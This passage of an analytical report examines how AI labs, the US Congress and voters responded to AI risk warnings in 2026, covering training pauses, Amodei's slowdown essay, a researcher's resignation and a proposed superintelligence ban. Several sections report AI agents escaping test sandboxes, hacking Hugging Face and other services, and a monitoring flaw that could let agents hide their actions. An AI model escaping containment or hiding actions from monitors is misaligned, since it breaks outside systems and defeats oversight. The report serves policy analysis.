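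Senior staff were among the signers, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic and, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain wrote that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as they can even if humanity does not, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.

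Some people who think very capable AI is possible, near and potentially disastrous are still building it. They blame the competition. That explanation is plausible but also convenient, since someone who enjoys the work and owns shares in the company would say the same.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of another developer, Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In Yudkowsky's argument, a fire alarm provides this kind of common knowledge. But the signers could not learn from the letter whether a rival company would slow down if theirs did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly found growing agreement that a slowdown might be necessary, but no laboratory that felt able to slow down alone.

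Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face in July had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

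Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 they had models whose failures were worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to Russell's asteroid argument only if preparation consists entirely of research on the models themselves. Governments could have used those three years to hire testers and write emergency procedures, neither of which requires a misbehaving model to study.

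He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law may forbid some of these agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed at once to the first step, whatever its competitors did.

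Sam Altman of OpenAI answered the same day that he agreed and would accept embedded evaluators too. He added the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, which collects these replies, also quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

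Others questioned Amodei's motives, among them David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. A limit on everyone's speed could help keep the leader in front, but it might also be a good idea, and a company in second place would have its own reasons to oppose it. The sensible response to a conflict of interest is to let somebody else set the limit. Amodei partly concedes this in his essay by asking governments to require evaluators at every leading company.

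Musk and Nadella gave up nothing that day by agreeing, but Altman's promise could hurt OpenAI, because evaluators who work inside a company may find things it would rather keep quiet. He made the promise within hours of a rival doing the same, which is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look safe.

### Pauses under competition

OpenAI had already slowed down by then. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that the reasons were the July attack and early evidence that its Astra model might cross the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Altman said the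 whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models is evidence against the claim that no company will slow down alone. Liu (2026) explains in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, why the decision could have been expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. In the second quarter, it had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion.

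The same figures support a less flattering explanation. Liu reports that some people online wondered whether companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell a responsible pause from a failed run, but embedded evaluators could, which is a practical argument for having them.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some got out, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

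Anthropic also paused some work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a several-week pause in its riskier training environments. Yet in February it had dropped its old pledge to pause and would no longer stop without a significant lead. This is roughly how the leader behaves in the Armstrong model when capabilities are public.

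Under a rule like that, if two companies are level and their models are equally dangerous, neither has promised to stop, because neither has a significant lead. The promise would apply mainly when one company is comfortably ahead and would lose least by pausing. The old pledge would also have applied in a close race, when the danger is greatest, though Anthropic can fairly say that stopping alone while a careless rival overtakes it would protect nobody.

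### What competition hid, and what it brought out

The clearest sign of hidden danger came from outside reviewers with access to OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new weaknesses in those systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

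So much may have stayed hidden for reasons other than rivalry. A company may not know about its own weaknesses, and publishing known ones before fixing them would help attackers. Competition probably made things worse by leaving less time to look, since OpenAI found many flaws in the few days when it stopped training and searched for them.

Competition also revealed some dangers. Companies told the public about their models' hacking skills because they wanted to show them off, and Altman matched Amodei's offer of evaluators almost immediately. Less predictably, the export controls that governments normally use to keep technology away from foreign rivals also delayed the release of American models at home in 2026.

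OpenAI showed some restraint despite the rivalry. It paused training twice, for about 25 days in all, but the pauses covered only part of its work, and it began releasing Astra between them, on 3 September. A delay of 25 days matters in an industry where a few months can separate the leader from its rivals, but a company can make it up. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants would require companies and perhaps governments to trust one another's promises, and so far they have mostly agreed only that someone should work out how to make that possible. The White House accord that six developers and suppliers signed in September is voluntary. Officials had shown that they could delay a release, but OpenAI decided for itself when to start and end each training pause.

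## Whether incidents and warnings change minds in time: the United States in 2026

In September 2026, within days of one researcher's resignation, dozens of members of Congress were promoting plans to regulate AI. By early December, none of those plans had become law. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing like a fire alarm would sound before somebody built AGI, and that autumn's events are a rough test of his claim.

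### What the July incidents changed

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this late in the month and, according to MeriTalk, later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organizations during tests run by outside companies. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave the model internet access. Similar failures at three developers suggest a weakness in how the industry tests its models, though a sceptic could call any one of them a configuration error.

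Congress already had AI bills to consider before the July incidents, so the existence of such bills in September does not show that the incidents changed anybody's mind. In March, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the building of new data centres until Congress passed laws against the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In April, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) described a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make developers give the Energy Department details of their most advanced models before release. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft on 4 June that required safety tests and independent audits.

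The government first responded in early August with a modest measure, a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the review's terms were still unclear in mid-September and that industry observers doubted it would have much force. Trump had signed an order for such a review in June, so it would probably have come anyway.

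On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to frightening new stories "nearly every day" about companies losing control of their technology. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties also cited the escapes in a September letter asking their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. The incidents evidently moved some legislators independently of the resignation, but most of Congress was still on its summer break.

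### A resignation and the days after it

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams quotes him as saying that many of his colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) has "in a decade" instead, which would put the date up to six years later.

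Other researchers soon supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the risk from present models was low, but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right about what many researchers believed.

Coxon's warning drew attention to his colleagues' opinions more than to any new incident. In Latané and Darley's experiment, he would be the student who stops filling in the questionnaire and says that the others can smell smoke too. He also gave up his job, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but does not make his forecast more accurate.

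The reaction in Congress began the next day. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, lists much of it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, called for a federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Hawley told Altman that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman with questions. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said "This is scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

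Hawley and Blumenthal were asking about an attack OpenAI had disclosed about six weeks earlier. The summer break explains some of the delay. Another explanation is that legislators found it easier to respond to a frightened person than to a technical report. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser, said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That can't be quite right, since academics had spoken to members at the House roundtable in April, but presumably few of them had warned Congress that their own employer might kill everyone.

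Amodei published his essay on slowing down on 12 September, and the heads of two rival developers agreed with him within hours. Democratic leaders then raised their demands. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators and said that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have". Ted Lieu, a House Democrat who had co-sponsored a "kill switch" bill in July, told CNN that if people could not turn off rogue AI agents, Congress might as well go to a Pacific island "and wait for the apocalypse".

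Some Republican leaders wanted action too. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill to address AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to make biological weapons, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread".

### Disbelief, rivalry and distrust

President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, resisted. On 13 September Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The next day Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

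Trump was denying that superintelligence is dangerous, not that anyone could build it, when he used the word "hoax", the clearest expression of disbelief from any American leader that autumn. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a week later he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Common Dreams adds that he promised to encourage it and "not rein it in". He had just renamed all AI "super intelligence", so these remarks don't show what he thinks of Bostrom's idea. If he does think a machine far more capable than people is possible, he is like Ruth, the invented engineer who trusts the off switch, except that he also wants to own the machine, so further evidence that it is feasible would give him another reason to hurry.

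Trump had earlier said that he favoured kill switches, according to the Hindustan Times. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible might still want a way to turn off a faulty system, but Trump had evidently not dismissed every danger.

Johnson accepted that somebody had to make sure the models were safe, but said this had to be balanced against national security. He rejected a moratorium because he thought China would get ahead. That concern is a much weaker reason to reject incident reporting or a working off switch, which would delay American developers very little. It is hard to judge from September alone whether Johnson would have let the House vote on such measures, because the House had only four working days left before the campaign.

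His later conduct fits what he said. In November he supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A politician who mainly fears losing to China would probably support binding rules against China sooner than ones on American companies.

Other opponents distrusted the people raising the alarm. David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they wanted protection from lawsuits if their products enabled "a truly damaging cyberattack". Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Trump made a similar point by asking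 when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Sacks and Cruz also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz called AI "scary stuff" the same week, so he could doubt Coxon and still take at least part of his warning seriously. The bill Cruz hoped to advance with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was about nuclear and biological threats rather than machines that escape control.

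The distrust matters for Yudkowsky's argument. People leave a building when an alarm rings partly because nobody suspects an alarm of having a motive. But they can dismiss a researcher's warning by questioning his politics, or a chief executive's by questioning his commercial interests.

So most of the people who refused gave reasons that would still apply if they came to believe superintelligence was feasible. Only Trump called the danger a hoax, and he also cited rivalry, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These were public statements in an election season, so they are weak evidence of private belief. But if they are taken at face value, an agreement with China would do more to answer Johnson's objection than proof that superintelligence is possible. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, also opposed a compulsory American pause without an international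 agreement.

### What the government and Congress produced

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord left room for regulation later. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks before, encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord could still be useful if the auditors are good and the companies listen to them, but a company that ignores an auditor's findings breaks no law.

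The bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's work, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. An emergency plan needs this legal power, and a legislator could vote for it without thinking superintelligence is possible.

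In October, three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced another bill on AI risk management, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

| Kind of response | Examples, July to early December 2026 | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Trump's "hoax" post; Johnson's warning about China; Schumer's and Luna's calls for action | Nothing |
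| Voluntary arrangements | August security review; 29 September accord | Only what they agreed to |
| Proposals in Congress | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing unless Congress passes them |
| New federal laws on AI safety | None | Nothing |
| Binding measures on related matters | November rule on Chinese access to computing power; local limits on data centres | Obey them, but neither tests whether a model is safe |

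The Commerce Department issued the November rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around the chip controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. It did so during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, so the July incidents and Coxon's warning probably had little to do with the rule.

### The proposed ban

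On 23 September, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. The bill uses the narrower of the two definitions described at the start of this report. It replaced the broader one, which would have covered AGI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text and official summary.

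The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more calculations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. Together they would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days. The leading developers have many more chips than that, so the pause would cover their new models even if superintelligence were impossible.

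The pause addresses the problem of lead time. If a department needs three years to hire testers and write rules, halting development stops the danger from growing in the meantime. This works only if foreign developers also stop or are at least three years behind, so the bill would direct the State Department to seek international agreements.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring lists the capacity to access secured systems without authorization among the bill's criteria. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the bill might restrict some existing systems, depending on how the department applied the criteria.

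Under the bill, certain company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The summary by Sanders and Casar compares the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, because it wanted "a more measured approach".

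Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), were still in committee in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Polls on the ban, and the election

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Overall, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The firm published the results on 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned, so most or all of the respondents must have answered before his warning spread. The proposal was therefore already popular before the warning could have had much effect on opinion.

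The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Respondents who wanted the pause but thought the ban went too far had to accept or reject both. So did those who thought superintelligence was impossible but were happy to see the companies slow down.

Bryson Gillette, the communications firm that had polled for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% believed people would have little or no control over it if it were built. Like Zhang and Dafoe's question about harm, the question about control measures fear but not whether respondents think such AI is possible.

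Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring, apparently citing the same poll, reports that 56% called the issue "a crucial or major factor".

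This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters could call any number of things a major factor. In other surveys where people had to choose, the economy and the state of democracy came far ahead. Local votes on data centres are no better a guide to views on superintelligence, since residents were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, according to Landes. Landes reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, while Crowell & Moring puts the number passed at over 40.

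### The position in early December

As of 4 December, Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, according to the Associated Press. Lawmakers had not decided whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own areas of responsibility.

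Some members of Congress were building a small capacity to respond to AI incidents anyway. More than two dozen representatives from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three chairs include Beyer, the congressman who studied machine learning. The caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out what happened. It could then advise Congress, but it could not order a company to disconnect a system.

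The Democrats have a majority but cannot pass a strong bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A narrow bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act could plausibly attract that many, but getting them to support a ban on superintelligence would be much harder.

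Trahan's plans for the FRONTIER Act show how the new majority could also make agreement harder. Politico reported that she was adding audits of recursive self-improvement and allowing states to keep stricter laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. This could make the bill stronger but lose Republican votes.

### What the two theories predicted

As Yudkowsky expected, experts kept arguing about whether AGI was near. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams contrasts his statement with that of the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the real danger was the people who control the technology.

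Yudkowsky was less accurate about embarrassment. He had said that only a fire alarm could make it socially safe to voice concern, and that none would sound before AGI. But by mid-September, a former president, senators from both parties and the heads of three leading developers had all publicly said they were worried, which gave members of Congress much less reason to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Agents that break out of a test and attack a company are also a reasonable thing to worry about, whereas he had expected the public to panic for bad reasons and over fairly trivial dangers.

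One could fairly reply that this was no fire alarm, because a fire alarm gets everyone to act together and the president was calling this one a hoax. But Yudkowsky had argued both that people would hide their worry and that they would fail to act together. In the United States, the first claim became much less true in a single week, while the second still largely held three months later.

Schubert argued that forecasters underestimate how hard people work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. The developers' pauses, the accord and the many bills fit that view, as does the large increase in legislators' activity after the danger became easier to see. But he also listed conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into disaster, including conflict and more immediate concerns. Johnson's argument about China is an example of the first, and voters' worry about prices of the second.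 Schubert's argument could therefore explain both the activity and the missing law, so neither gives it much support.

The lack of a law after five months is weak evidence for any position. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, but took nearly two years after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed to pass its main financial reform, the Dodd–Frank Act. Neither delay seems unusual for Congress, and a five-month record cannot show which one the AI response will resemble.

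Whether a response comes in time also depends on when the danger arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, a law that takes two years will come too late, even though Schubert was right that people would respond. If superintelligence is twenty years away, the same law would leave plenty of time to hire testers and rehearse emergency plans.

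### Other explanations for the alarm

The United States over these five months is a single case, and several events in it happened close together. OpenAI began releasing Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and Coxon resigned five days later, eight weeks before an election. Without a comparable autumn in which the July incidents didn't happen, nobody can say how much of the reaction they caused.

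The election, rather than the incidents and warnings, may explain some of the response. Obama urged Democrats at a fundraiser to make AI central to their agenda in Congress and on the campaign trail, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 rushed out AI plans in September. But many of the senators who reacted fastest, including Hawley, Cruz, Blumenthal and Sanders, were not up for re-election in 2026, so fear of losing their seats that November cannot explain what they did, though they may have wanted to help their parties or themselves later. The new House caucus also began work after the vote, when members could have dropped the subject.

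Concern about jobs is another possible cause. A legislator whose constituents fear losing their work to AI has a reason to support regulation, whatever she thinks about the risk of human extinction. In July, Warner had already proposed a fund to retrain workers.

Opposition to data centres is harder to separate from alarm about AI, because some politicians campaigned on both. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. After Coxon resigned, Lawrence said that even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was too great. He called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, and won the seat. His voters may have wanted cheaper electricity, protection from rogue AI, or just a Democratic representative.

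By December, the Nvidia scandal had increased the sense of urgency in Congress about new rules, according to the Associated Press, although the scandal concerned chips and espionage rather than machines escaping control.

Researchers could learn more by asking the same people the same questions again. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 national security practitioners closed on 15 July, just before OpenAI's disclosure. If the same practitioners answered it again, the change in their forecasts would show whether the incidents and warnings had affected their beliefs about superintelligence, its timing and its dangers. Putting both rounds of questions to officials in a country without an election that autumn would help to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the campaign.
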